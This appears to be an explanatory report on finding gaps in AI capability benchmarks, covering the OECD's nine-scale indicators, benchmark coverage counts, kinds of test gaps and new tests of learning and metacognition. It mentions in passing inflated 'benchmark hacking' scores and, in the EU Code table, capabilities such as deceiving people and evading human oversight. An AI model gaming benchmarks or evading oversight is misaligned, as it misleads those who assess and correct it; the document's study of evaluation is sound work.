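# Finding the gaps in AI capability benchmarks and designing independent tests and competitions to fill them

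## What capability levels and benchmarks are, and why the OECD wants new tests

Researchers and companies compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU-Pro, for example, consists of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and a system's score is the share it answers correctly. Benchmarks cover AI abilities unevenly. Researchers have built them for language and vision for decades, but social interaction and creativity lack formal tests, and the most demanding kinds of performance in any field often do too. *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, a chapter of a June 2025 report by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, proposed to identify the levels of ability that lack adequate tests and to develop a programme that would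 supply independent results for them.

### Scores and what they measure

Unlike a benchmark, a competition has an organiser, a deadline and usually a prize. In 2005, for instance, the US defence research agency DARPA paid $2 million to the Stanford University team whose driverless car was fastest over a desert course of about 130 miles. Results from benchmarks and competitions often appear on a leaderboard, a public table that ranks systems by score. One leaderboard in *All evaluations*, the catalogue of the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, ranks models by how well they build interactive 3D scenes, based on blind votes between pairs of results.

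Benchmarks become less useful when they are saturated or contaminated. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems all score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer tell them apart. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o1 model scored 0.893 on MMLU-Pro. That left less than eleven percentage points for later models to gain, so the benchmark was nearing saturation. A benchmark is contaminated when its test items or their answers appear in a system's training data. A model trained on an old exam paper and its marking key may answer that paper perfectly and then fail a new one of the same difficulty.

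Even a new, uncontaminated test can measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. ChatGPT can outscore graduate students on the GRE, the US admissions test for graduate study, but its score would show that it is fit for graduate work only if it also had the untested abilities that human candidates have. The OECD team similarly objects that nobody can say which human abilities o1's score of 0.893 represents, or whether it means AI is ready for use throughout the economy.

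The OECD came to this view after some years of using human tests to assess AI. *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* describes how the OECD asked experts in 2016 and again in 2021/22 to judge how AI would perform on the literacy and numeracy questions of its Survey of Adult Skills. A further study collected judgements on science questions for 15-year-olds. By 2025 the OECD had concluded that such tests are useful mainly as inspiration for new ones that suit AI.

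### Testing a task and testing an ability

A task test checks whether a system can do one specific piece of work, such as placing a tile on a roof, while an ability test measures how well it does a whole class of work, such as handling objects of varying shape and weight. Laying tiles is one example of that class.

Labour economists have preferred to analyse work by task, because an occupation consists of many tasks and technology affects each one differently. The OECD accepts that this was an advance for economics but gives two reasons not to describe AI in the same way. First, a modern economy contains thousands or tens of thousands of distinct tasks, far more than a policy maker can follow, while there are few basic abilities. Second, most tasks require several abilities, and AI may have these to very different degrees. If a robot drops a roof tile, it may have misjudged where the roof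 edge was, gripped too loosely or taken the steps in the wrong order, and an observer cannot tell which from the failure alone.

Task-based measurement is also limited to the tasks that someone observes. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, matched millions of conversations with Claude to tasks in O*NET, a US database of occupations. The OECD objects that this covers only work people do through a chat window.

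However, abilities can't be observed directly. An observer can watch a robot lay tiles, but a claim about its "manipulation" ability has to be inferred from a sample of tasks and extended to all the others, so it is only as good as the sample. The OECD's choice to test abilities therefore makes construct validity far more important than it would be in a task-based approach.

### Nine scales of five levels

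The OECD published its AI Capability Indicators on 3 June 2025 as a beta version, open to correction. They consist of nine scales, each covering a broad human ability. Each scale has five capability levels, which describe stages in the development of that ability. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, such as retrieving web pages with Google Search. At level 5, an AI system would reproduce every aspect of the human ability. The levels in between describe different kinds of performance, not simply higher scores. On the vision scale, for example, a level 3 system copes with modest changes in lighting and in an object's appearance, while a level 4 system would cope with large changes and use its own feedback to improve its performance.

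Human abilities are the standard for comparison because they change little over time. A framework based only on benchmark scores has to be rebuilt whenever AI surpasses the benchmarks, but a description of what people can do remains usable until AI has matched all of it.

The OECD worked on the scales over five years with a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts. In late 2024, 25 researchers from AI, psychology and education reviewed the result. Some judged whether the whole framework was comprehensive, and others judged single scales in their own fields. In its executive summary, the OECD counts more than 50 outside experts, including the 32 who wrote the chapters of a companion technical report. That report contains a draft tenth scale, for consciousness, which the OECD left out of the beta release.

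The OECD has stated the rule for assigning a level in two ways. The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* (2025) requires a system to "consistently and reliably" possess most aspects of the capability at that level. In the chapter on method, a rating means that AI can simulate *all* aspects of the capability up to that level. The difference between "most" and "all" decided at least one rating. Large language models, the text-producing systems behind products such as ChatGPT, were on the border between levels 2 and 3 on the language scale. They reasoned poorly, stated false information as fact (hallucination) and could not go on learning while in use. The experts still rated them at level 3 because they had most of the other aspects. Under the stricter wording, they would have stayed at level 2. Anyone who turns these levels into tests will have to choose between a rule that can pass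 a system with a serious and persistent defect and one that can keep a system at a lower level because it lacks a single component.

The ratings below describe the state of the art in November 2024, before the release of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 and before the AI agents of 2025.

| Scale | Level, November 2024 | Systems behind the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Large language models such as GPT-4o |
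| Social interaction | 2 | Large language models; social robots such as Sony's AIBO |
| Problem solving | 2 | Symbolic systems for logistics planning and model checking |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, Google's game-playing program |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Large language models |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Large language models and related generative AI |
| Vision | 3 | Specialised vision systems |
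| Manipulation | 2 | Robotic arms in controlled factory settings |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots and industrial automation |

No single system in 2024 had all nine ratings, so together they describe a more complete system than anyone had built. Each rating is for the best system of any type. The 3 for creativity is AlphaZero's, for example, while language models were rated 2. On problem solving, the OECD team put language models at level 1, below older symbolic programs, which work by explicit rules. Systems at the same level could also have different strengths. GPT-4o and AIBO, a robot dog, were both rated 2 for social interaction. GPT-4o's rating came largely from its memory for past exchanges, whereas AIBO has a body and basic perception but much weaker problem solving.

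Every rating was a 2 or a 3 because of how the experts wrote the scales. The lower levels describe what AI had already achieved and the upper levels describe what remained, so the state of the art was bound to land near the middle, as the OECD acknowledges. The ratings are therefore a poor measure of how far AI had come in absolute terms, and a 3 in vision is not equal to a 3 in language. A test would have to capture the written descriptions of the levels, which matter more than the numbers.

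### Where the tests run out

The OECD writes that each scale would ideally rest on formal tests that give comparable results for people and machines. Many areas have no such tests, so the experts used whatever evidence they could find, including benchmarks, competitions and analyses of individual systems, and relied on their own judgement for the rest. The bottom levels cover problems that everyone agrees are solved, and the middle levels often have standard benchmarks. The upper levels describe performance that is only now emerging or that no one has evaluated, so the experts supplied estimates for those levels.

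This pattern probably stems largely from the way research works. Researchers tend to write tests for abilities that AI partly has, because a test that every system passes or every system fails can't show which systems are better, and a set of zero scores leaves little to publish. The upper levels are also difficult to test because they involve abilities such as coping with unfamiliar surroundings, which are hard to measure with a list of questions and an answer key.

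Expert judgement is a reasonable substitute for a test when AI systems are far below a capability level. If no informed person believes that robots can match human hands, a measurement would add little. As systems approach the level, informed people begin to disagree and have no test result to settle the matter. The OECD expects many researchers to dispute its 2024 ratings.

The OECD's expert judgements about hallucination vary from scale to scale. The experts placed solving hallucination at level 5 on the knowledge scale and critical thinking at level 5 on the language scale, but the metacognition scale puts critical evaluation of one's own knowledge at level 3. The OECD attributes the spread to different views of how hard the problem is and says that later versions may need to harmonise them. A good test of the underlying ability would show when AI had acquired it, though not which level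 it belongs to.

The OECD also suggests that reaching level 5, the top level, on all nine scales could serve as a benchmark for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches the full range of human cognitive and social abilities. Governments could then check the claims of technology leaders against evidence. But evidence is scarcest at level 5. Without new tests, a government that used the scales this way would be comparing the opinions of the OECD's experts with those of a company's executives, though the experts' opinions deserve some extra weight because they have less to gain from the answer.

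More benchmarks of the existing kind would not be enough either. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has dismissed many capability claims as "benchmark hacking". *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* (July 2026), a guest post by the professor and consultant Lee Tiedrich on the OECD's AI policy site, draws on the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*. Tiedrich writes that evaluations often fail to anticipate how AI performs in real use, because the results are inflated or the test setting differs too much from the real world. A test for a missing level therefore has to produce results that outsiders have reason to believe, which depends on who runs the test as well as what is in it.

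### The plan for new tests and what has become of it

The OECD proposed to begin with a workshop in 2026 to discuss candidate levels for new tests or competitions and identify existing assessment approaches. Initial development work would follow in 2027. The long-term goal is an ongoing programme of tests that publishes "independent and authoritative" results for levels that lack them. The OECD proposes to fill only the gaps at levels worth watching because new AI capabilities may be about to develop there.

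Alongside this work, the OECD planned to update the ratings for the first time at the beginning of 2026, study research plans that might lead to breakthroughs, and regularly survey experts on abilities that public benchmarks do not assess. It also opened an online repository to which researchers can submit benchmarks, and its expert group judges whether each one is suitable for the scales. The repository is an easy way to find out whether a test that seems to be missing already exists.

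The project team calls its eventual aim a "PISA for AI", after the Programme for International Student Assessment, in which the OECD has tested 15-year-olds for 25 years. The OECD argues that it should do this work itself because it answers to the public through its member governments and has long experience comparing test results across countries. Both points are fair, but that experience is with human test-takers, and AI models may have been trained on the test questions.

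Web and news searches in early December 2026 found no public record of the workshop or the updated ratings. The project's page, the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, mentioned neither in June 2026. The most recent entries in the OECD's list of AI publications, which run from February to November 2026, include no new ratings. This is weak evidence, because the list also omits a paper the project published in May. The OECD may have held an invitation-only workshop without announcing it.

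The team seems to have turned its attention from new tests to other work. The European Commission's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities*, which had appeared by February 2026 on Futurium, a Commission website for discussing digital policy, gives the OECD project's two priorities for 2026 as keeping the indicators up to date and linking AI capabilities to job tasks and skills. New tests are not among them. The team has since produced work on the link to jobs. On 1 April it was due to present a database of occupations at a conference session, the OECD's *AI's Implications for work* (2026). The May paper, *The OECD AI exposure measure*, compares AI's capability profile on the nine scales with the profile that each occupation requires, and treats an occupation as more exposed when the gap is smaller.

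The missing tests matter more because the exposure measure is built on the ratings, so any weakness in the ratings carries over to it. The paper places AI closest to routine information processing and administrative work, and furthest from occupations that need contextual judgement and interpersonal understanding. The OECD says that formal assessments are lacking in some fields, including social interaction, so the second part of that finding rests partly on expert opinion.

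## How to find and rank the gaps in existing tests

To find missing tests, researchers first list the abilities or capability levels that ought to have tests. They then match existing benchmarks to the items on the list, count the benchmarks for each item, and check their quality, because even a thousand questions on an ability may reveal nothing about it if they have leaked. Finally, they rank the gaps, because no programme has the resources to fill them all. By late 2026 several groups had made such lists and counted coverage, but few had checked the quality of the tests they counted or given a rule for ranking the gaps.

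A gap in testing is different from a gap in ability. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues, 2026) surveys things that AI systems still do poorly, such as keeping a consistent memory between sessions. Another is revising a belief when new evidence arrives, which many models did unreliably on a benchmark called Belief-R. Researchers know about that weakness because a test for it exists. A testing programme should focus more on abilities for which no existing test could show whether AI has them.

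### The map decides which gaps can appear

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), no taxonomy of AI capabilities is widely accepted. The choice of taxonomy matters because a search can find gaps only in the categories it covers. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a project on how to report test results, sorts 635 benchmarks into 18 categories such as mathematics, law, finance and software engineering. Its list is a convenient starting point because the duplicates have already been removed. But it has no category for social interaction, creativity or physical manipulation, so someone relying on it would not notice that tests of these are scarce.

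The European Union's map is its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which turns the AI Act's duties for the most powerful models into specific commitments. The Code lists 13 capabilities (things a model can do) and nine propensities (things it tends to do). Because the Code aims to prevent serious harm, it includes offensive cyber skills and evading human oversight but leaves out creativity.

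Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) draws on psychology and neuroscience to divide human cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions (planning, inhibition and mental flexibility). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

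Burnell and colleagues find many useful benchmarks for problem solving, perception and world knowledge, but large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, a blog post published with the paper, Burnell and Kelly (2026) add executive functions to the list and invite contest entrants to write tests for these five abilities, which they say have the largest gaps. Neither text gives a count of benchmarks, so the list rests on the judgement of well-informed people. Its change from four items to five within a day suggests that the cutoff for a large gap is imprecise.

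The DeepMind and OECD maps would reveal different gaps in the same benchmarks. The OECD has a scale for creativity, whereas Burnell and colleagues doubt that anyone can isolate creativity objectively and divide its components among other faculties in DeepMind's map. The OECD also puts knowledge, learning and memory on a single scale. Because tests of factual knowledge are plentiful, that scale could hide a shortage of tests of learning that DeepMind's map would show.

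Neither the EU's list nor DeepMind's has levels, so researchers who find plenty of reasoning benchmarks can't tell from either list whether those benchmarks stop at the OECD's level 2 or reach its level 4. The OECD has five levels on each of nine scales, which makes 45 categories. Anyone who assigns tests to them has to judge how demanding each test is as well as what it is about.

### Counting coverage

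In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) counted how many public benchmark questions relate to each item in the EU Code. They first read the technical reports of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to see which benchmarks the companies cite. They chose five, including MMLU, a large set of academic and professional exam questions, and added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of 2,500 questions written by experts. The six benchmarks contained 194,955 questions in total.

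Human experts then labelled each of 597 sampled questions with every capability and propensity it tested. Three language models labelled the same sample, and the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed most closely with the experts, to label the whole collection. Its agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. Kappa allows for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

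The result is a coverage matrix, a table with a row for each test and a column for each place on the map. Each cell gives the number of questions in that test that belong to that place. Across all the tests, some of the 13 capabilities had far more questions than others.

| Capability in the EU Code | Questions, of 194,955 |
|---|---|
| Processing several modalities, such as text and images | 9,502 |
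| Long-horizon planning | 851 |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving | 642 |
| Controlling physical systems | 277 |
| Using tools, including computers | 191 |
| Learning new tasks | 169 |
| Offensive cyber skills | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge | 17 |
| Reasoning about itself | 11 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Replicating or improving itself | 0 |
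| Automated AI research and development | 0 |

By contrast, more than 100,000 questions received the label for hallucination, a propensity. The rows of the matrix also show where coverage depends on a single test. All 11 questions on a model's reasoning about itself come from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, and the BBQ benchmark supplies 96% of the questions on discriminatory bias. If BBQ became saturated, the bias column would have few useful questions left, even though its total would be unchanged.

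Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, counted whole benchmarks instead. They collected the 37 benchmarks whose results Anthropic, Google and OpenAI published with the releases of Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, reasoning that developers work to improve these scores. Their map, adapted from an earlier review of AI agents, sorts cognitive functions into three tiers. L1 contains functions that AI performs well, such as language comprehension. L2 contains functions with partial progress, such as planning and working memory. L3 contains functions that AI researchers have rarely explored, such as cognitive flexibility, lifelong learning and theory of mind (working out what other people think).

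GPT-5.2 listed the functions that each benchmark tests, and the highest tier among those functions became the benchmark's tier. Nearly all of the 37 benchmarks were in L2. Mineault and colleagues name two clear exceptions: ARC-AGI-2, which requires a system to discover rules it has never seen, and τ²-bench, which tests how well a system cooperates with users in customer support. The suite that OpenAI published with GPT-4 in 2023 had included several L1 benchmarks, so developers' tests had become more demanding but had not reached far into L3.

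Part of that result is expected, because the map defines L3 as the tier that researchers have rarely explored. But the study does show that the shortage of L3 benchmarks lasted until late 2025 in the suites that matter most to developers. Newer models have since replaced all three, and someone would have to repeat the count on the new models' suites.

### What a count can get wrong

A zero in *Bench-2-CoP* means only that Prandi and colleagues found no coverage of a capability in the benchmarks they selected. They left out coding and mathematics benchmarks and included no tests of agents, meaning systems that act in an environment such as a web browser. Benchmarks for automated AI research did exist. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, list MLE-Bench and MLGym, both made of machine-learning tasks, among 43 agent benchmarks.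 A body that commissioned a first test of AI research skills because of the zero would therefore be wasting its money. The selection was reasonable for Prandi and colleagues' purpose, which was to find out whether the benchmarks that companies cite in public could support a claim of compliance with the Code.

The size of a benchmark is also a poor guide to what it covers. MMLU supplies 115,700 of the questions in *Bench-2-CoP*, but its test has only about 14,000. The larger figure appears to include the practice questions that come with it for training. Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring breadth. They used GPT-5 to match agent tasks to branches of O*NET, the US occupational database, and defined coverage as

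coverage = branches that at least one task reaches ÷ all branches on the map.

On this measure, the 12,251 tasks of WebShop, an online-shopping benchmark, cover 8.7% of the map of work domains, while the 220 tasks of GDPval, drawn from professional work, cover 47.8%. Breadth alone can also mislead, because a single task is enough to mark a branch as covered. Together, the 43 benchmarks cover 85.4% of the work skills on the map, but their tasks are concentrated in two skills, getting information and working with computers, and very few involve interpersonal skills. A gap study therefore needs to report both breadth and the number of tasks in each branch.

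Labels can also be wrong, and the usual checks are weakest for rare categories, which matter most in a search for gaps. A random sample of 597 questions from the *Bench-2-CoP* collection would contain, on average, about 0.1 questions on offensive cyber skills. The comparison with human experts therefore tested how well Gemini recognised common categories but provided almost no evidence about rare ones. Prandi and colleagues reply that the zero counts would hold even with considerable labelling error. This is plausible because few exam questions test whether a model can copy itself.

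Another result from Prandi and colleagues looks like a mistake. Gemini labelled 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as tests of a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, and exactly 1,852 as tests of hallucination. Prandi and colleagues treat the first figure as a sign of the exam's forward-looking design, but the exam consists of hard academic questions, so Gemini more likely attached the same set of labels to most of them. Mineault and colleagues ran their classification 50 times, but repetition shows only whether a model is consistent. Wang and colleagues had two people check 90 of GPT-5's mappings and found about 90% agreement, which is reassuring at least for the common branches.

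A deeper problem is that a task can require an ability without measuring it. Most of the 9,502 "multimodal" questions in *Bench-2-CoP* are plain text that describes something visual, such as a geometry problem with its diagram put into words. Gemini also classified factual questions in MMLU as tests of hallucination because a wrong answer would be false, but not knowing a fact is different from making one up.

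*Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) examines 522 prominent benchmarks for six features of work inside organisations, such as scattered information, divided authority and conflicting interests. For each feature, it records whether the benchmark's description merely mentions it, whether the developers claim to include it, and whether the benchmark measures it with a separate result. Developers claim to include even one of the six in only 118 benchmarks, or 23%. Two of the paper's four authors work for Mercor, a company that makes AI evaluations, so they have some interest in finding a gap, but the three-way distinction is sound and useful regardless.

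One of their examples shows why a separate result matters. After a merger, a personnel officer must work out the official start date of a group of employees from a handbook, a merger agreement, an outside consultant and several other sources, some of which conflict. The calculation is trivial, but an agent could still get the date wrong by trusting the wrong document or asking the wrong person, and a single pass rate would not distinguish these errors from bad arithmetic. Demand annotation rates each question by how much of each ability it requires. This gives finer labels than a yes or no, but they too describe what a task needs.

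Researchers can also look for gaps without a map. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts, to see which concepts ten benchmarks activate in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Many of the least covered concepts concern the AI's knowledge of itself. A concept may be active only because a question touches on a topic, so the method can suggest where to look but can't establish that a benchmark tests an ability.

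None of these studies is strong enough to justify a new test by itself, but they agree on two gaps. All but the two studies that look at work find that benchmarks cover metacognition poorly. Those two find little coverage of dealing with other people, as do Burnell and Mineault. The studies used different maps and different collections of benchmarks, so their agreement is better evidence than any single count.

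### Six kinds of gap

An empty column is the easiest gap to recognise. Five other kinds can exist in a column full of questions.

| Kind of gap | How to recognise it | What would close it |
|---|---|---|
| No test | No benchmark or competition reaches the level | A new test |
| Saturated test | The best systems score close to the maximum | Harder tasks |
| Contaminated test | Questions or answers are in training data | New questions, kept hidden |
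| Mixed abilities | One score covers several abilities | Separate scores, or extra tests of each part |
| No human baseline | Nobody has tested people under the same conditions | A study with human test-takers |
| No independent run | Only developers have reported results | A run by an outside body |

The last two kinds are usually the easiest to fix, since they need no new questions. A programme that responds to every gap by building a new benchmark will overlook them. Burnell and colleagues point out that many of the good benchmarks are fully public, so contamination is probably widespread. Researchers can find the tests that lack an independent run by filling in the coverage matrix twice, once with all results and once with only those from outsiders. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) separates first-party from third-party evaluations in this way.

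If a valid test of level 2 is saturated, AI has reached level 2, which is useful to know. Saturation leaves a gap only when no more demanding test is available to measure what comes next.

Mixed abilities are harder to avoid, because some abilities draw on others. Social cognition, for example, draws on memory and reasoning. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026), a taxonomy for language models, recommends follow-up tests when a system fails at a combined ability, to find out whether a supporting ability is at fault.

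A test may also lack the conditions that a level describes. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) examines 40 benchmarks and finds that only five run in software containers or live settings, the most realistic types. None systematically measures how safety declines over a long interaction. If a level requires reliable behaviour over weeks, a benchmark of short episodes belongs at a lower level, however many tasks it has. The higher level then has no test.

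### Four criteria for ranking

The OECD's own criterion is how close AI is to a breakthrough. The OECD expects its planned monthly survey of experts, modelled on the University of Chicago's panel of economists, to give early signs that researchers have started work on abilities that used to be too difficult. Open disagreement among experts about whether AI has reached a level would be another good sign that a breakthrough is near.

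Ranking gaps by nearness has to allow for the time it takes to build a test. Mineault and colleagues note that handwriting and speech recognition took close to 20 years to go from first benchmarks to human-level performance, while recent language and reasoning benchmarks saturated in about two. If a test takes a year to write and covers only the next small step, half of its useful life could be over by the time it appears. This is a reason to aim some tests one level beyond what systems are about to reach.

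Gaps can have at least two kinds of consequences, for safety and for work, and ranking by one can give a different order from ranking by the other. For example, the ability to evade human oversight matters a great deal for safety, though no job requires it. Manual dexterity matters to millions of workers but is much less relevant to the EU's list of systemic risks. A single ranking would have to weigh safety against work, so it seems better to keep two lists and say openly how much of the budget goes to each.

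A level is feasible to test if someone could write tasks for it that competent graders would score alike. Giving feasibility the same weight as the other criteria is dangerous because the ranking would tend to reproduce a bias in existing benchmarks. Wang and colleagues conclude that benchmark makers already favour fields where tasks are easy to specify and answers are easy to verify. They estimate that 88% of management work is digital, yet only 1.4% of the benchmark examples they mapped concern management. For legal work the figures are 70% and 0.3%. It is safer to use feasibility only to remove levels that nobody knows how to test, and to rank the rest by the other criteria.

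Cost then limits how many of the remaining levels a programme can cover. Tests that involve other people are expensive, so developers often save money by having language models play the people. Barres and colleagues say it is still an open question whether the models are valid substitutes. A cheap test of social interaction that uses simulated people might therefore leave the gap unfilled.

### Which missing levels matter most for work

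The OECD already has a suitable instrument for consequences that concern jobs. *The OECD AI exposure measure* expresses the gap between AI and each occupation as a Capability Gap index. InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks* (2026) reports that, among major groups, the index is lowest for office and administrative support, at 0.8, and highest for community and social services, at 6.4. The index is 2.0 for production work and 5.8 for legal and educational occupations.

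The OECD built the measure to study jobs, but the same data could be used to rank tests. *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators* gives the example of one teaching task, adapting methods and materials to students' varying needs. The OECD tentatively puts this task at level 5 in language and social interaction and level 4 in problem solving. With requirements like these for every occupation, an analyst could count the workers whose jobs need each untested level and rank the levels with more workers higher.

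The simple total overstates the importance of some levels. If a job requires level 5 in both language and social interaction, progress in language alone would still leave AI far short of the job's requirements. The analyst should also count the workers for whom a given scale is the main remaining obstacle, since a breakthrough on that scale would change their exposure soonest.

A second use would show where errors in the ratings affect the results most. InvestmentNews reports that if AI's cognitive capabilities rose by one level, high exposure would spread from clerical work to computing, mathematics, business and finance, and parts of management and the life sciences. An expert rating that is one level too low would distort the present results by as much. The OECD could raise each rating by one level in turn and see how many occupations change place. A new test would be very valuable where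 a scale has no test at the next level and raising its rating shifts the results sharply.

The index can't supply the whole ranking. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* explains that the index measures potential exposure and does not predict job losses, which also depend on costs, regulation and whether organisations adopt the technology. The index also leaves out dangers outside work. Because the OECD's ratings are uncertain, an analyst should use it to compare broad groups of workers and ignore small differences.

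### An invented example

Suppose a panel wants to find which levels of a negotiation scale existing tests miss. At level 1 a system states a fixed offer, and at level 2 it bargains over one price. At level 3 it makes trade-offs across several issues with one partner. At level 4 it negotiates over several days with multiple parties whose interests conflict, and at level 5 it matches skilled human negotiators in every setting. The panel finds six benchmarks and sorts their tasks by level.

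| Benchmark | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Result of the quality check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Saturated |
| B | 500 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Saturated |
| C | 0 | 900 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Sound; AI matches people |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1,200 | 0 | 0 | Answers online for three years |
| E | 0 | 0 | 150 | 50 | 0 | Also requires contract law; one score |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | No human baseline; only its developer has run it |
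| Total | 4,500 | 2,900 | 1,350 | 90 | 0 | |

Level 5 has no tasks, and level 4 has only 1% of the 8,840 tasks. Level 3 has plenty of tasks, but the quality check shows that it has no trustworthy result, because D has leaked and a failure on E may be a failure to understand contracts. A and B are saturated, which does no harm because Benchmark C shows that AI has reached level 2. The panel's three candidates are therefore levels 3, 4 and 5.

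Experts disagree about whether the best systems have reached level 3, and several laboratories have begun work on negotiations between many parties. Nobody can describe a research plan that would lead to level 5. The panel estimates from occupational data that level 3 is the highest level needed in jobs held by 2 million people, level 4 in jobs held by 6 million and level 5 in jobs held by 1 million. Level 5 also fails the feasibility hurdle, because the experts can't agree on how to score it.

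The panel ranks level 4 first because it matters to the most workers and will take longest to test, since the test needs groups of paid participants over several days. Benchmark F is a starting point, but it still needs more than its current 40 tasks, results from human participants, and a run by an outside group. Level 3 ranks second in importance, but the panel can start on it at once because writing hidden replacements for D's questions is cheap. Those replacements would also settle the present dispute. For level 5, the panel will keep relying on the expert survey until the first level 4 results come in.

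## Tests for learning, memory and metacognition

In November 2024 the OECD rated AI at level 3 for knowledge, learning and memory, and at level 2 for metacognition and critical thinking. Levels 4 and 5 on these scales describe systems that keep learning while they work and can tell when a task is beyond their abilities. AI scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in unfamiliar games, have since risen from almost zero to near-perfect, and the AA-Omniscience question set now measures how often models guess. But there is still no adequate test for much of what levels 4 and 5 describe, including learning that builds up over weeks.

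### What the upper levels require

| Scale and level | What a system must do | The OECD's example |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, learning and memory, 4 | Learn step by step from the world and from other agents, notice gaps in its knowledge, and balance trying new things against using what works | Household tasks; supporting the elderly |
| Knowledge, learning and memory, 5 | Combine different kinds of knowledge, learning and memory, and adapt in real time | Scientific research; arguing legal cases |
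| Metacognition and critical thinking, 4 | Judge its own knowledge and confidence on ambiguous problems in unfamiliar fields, with incomplete information | Deciding whether some paperwork has all its attachments or whether to ask someone |
| Metacognition and critical thinking, 5 | Weigh goals, resources and skills, and decide when to delegate, improve itself or give up | Finding a file named after an eclipse "or similar" and emailing it, after judging what is similar enough and whether email is available |

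For the first scale, the OECD experts judged AI systems by their design, asking what kinds of information a system could store, retrieve and learn. They put language models at level 3 largely because these models stop learning when their training ends. The experts also listed measurements that someone could develop, such as how efficiently a system stores memories, whether it finds the relevant ones, and how accurately it generalises from what it has learned. Analysing the design is a sensible start, but the model is only one part of an AI system. Other software can record what happened and feed that record back to the model, so the whole system may learn something new while the model stays the same.

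The evidence for the second scale came from three tasks in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models. One tests whether a model can pick out the information it needs to answer a question. Known Unknowns tests whether it can tell if a fact is likely to be knowable, and VitaminC tests how it reasons about conflicting evidence. The experts estimated how much metacognition each question demanded and compared their estimates with the models' results. They also compared these results with those on general benchmarks to see whether the questions were sensitive to metacognition or merely difficult. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generally performed at levels 2 to 3. However, all three tasks consist of short written questions, which cannot show whether a system would abandon a long project at the right moment.

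### Separating learning from recall

A system that does well after a lesson may have learned from it or may have already known the material. The simplest way to tell is to invent the material, such as the rules of a fictional company, and give the same test to two copies of the system, only one of which has had the lesson. The difference between their scores is the effect of the lesson. Studies of human learning need two similar groups of people for this, but AI testers can use exact copies.

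The final test needs both repeated and new problems. Suppose the experienced copy answers 95% of the repeated problems correctly but only 55% of the new ones, and the fresh copy scores 50% on both. Then the experienced copy has mostly stored answers and learned very little about the rules behind them.

*PotARCin* (2026) applies a similar idea to ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles from 2019. A solver sees a few examples of a coloured grid being transformed, infers the rule and applies it to a new grid. The best models have almost saturated that benchmark, and *PotARCin* tests whether a model that has inferred a rule can reuse it in closely related applications. Its definition of "skill acquisition" covers only inference within one task, not learning over a longer period. Most tests of learning in AI have the same limit, including the most informative one to date.

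### Unfamiliar games

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark made up of small video games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. There are no instructions, so the player must work out what the keys do and how to win. The game waits for each move, so fast reactions are no advantage. Later levels combine mechanics from earlier ones, so a player who learned nothing at the start will probably fail towards the end.

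The designers took several steps to rule out recall. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols, and draw only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. Each game has to differ from existing video games and from the rest of the set. The designers consider two games too alike if a single program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. Only 25 of the 135 games are public. The other 110 are harder and use largely different mechanics, so practice on the public games should help little.

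The foundation added this last precaution because the hidden puzzles in its earlier benchmarks resembled the public ones. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 on ARC-AGI-2, the model's reasoning used the puzzles' number code for colours, although the prompt had not mentioned that code. The model's training data had evidently included such puzzles.

Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished it at first sight. For each level that an AI system completes, the score is

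level score = (human moves ÷ AI moves)²

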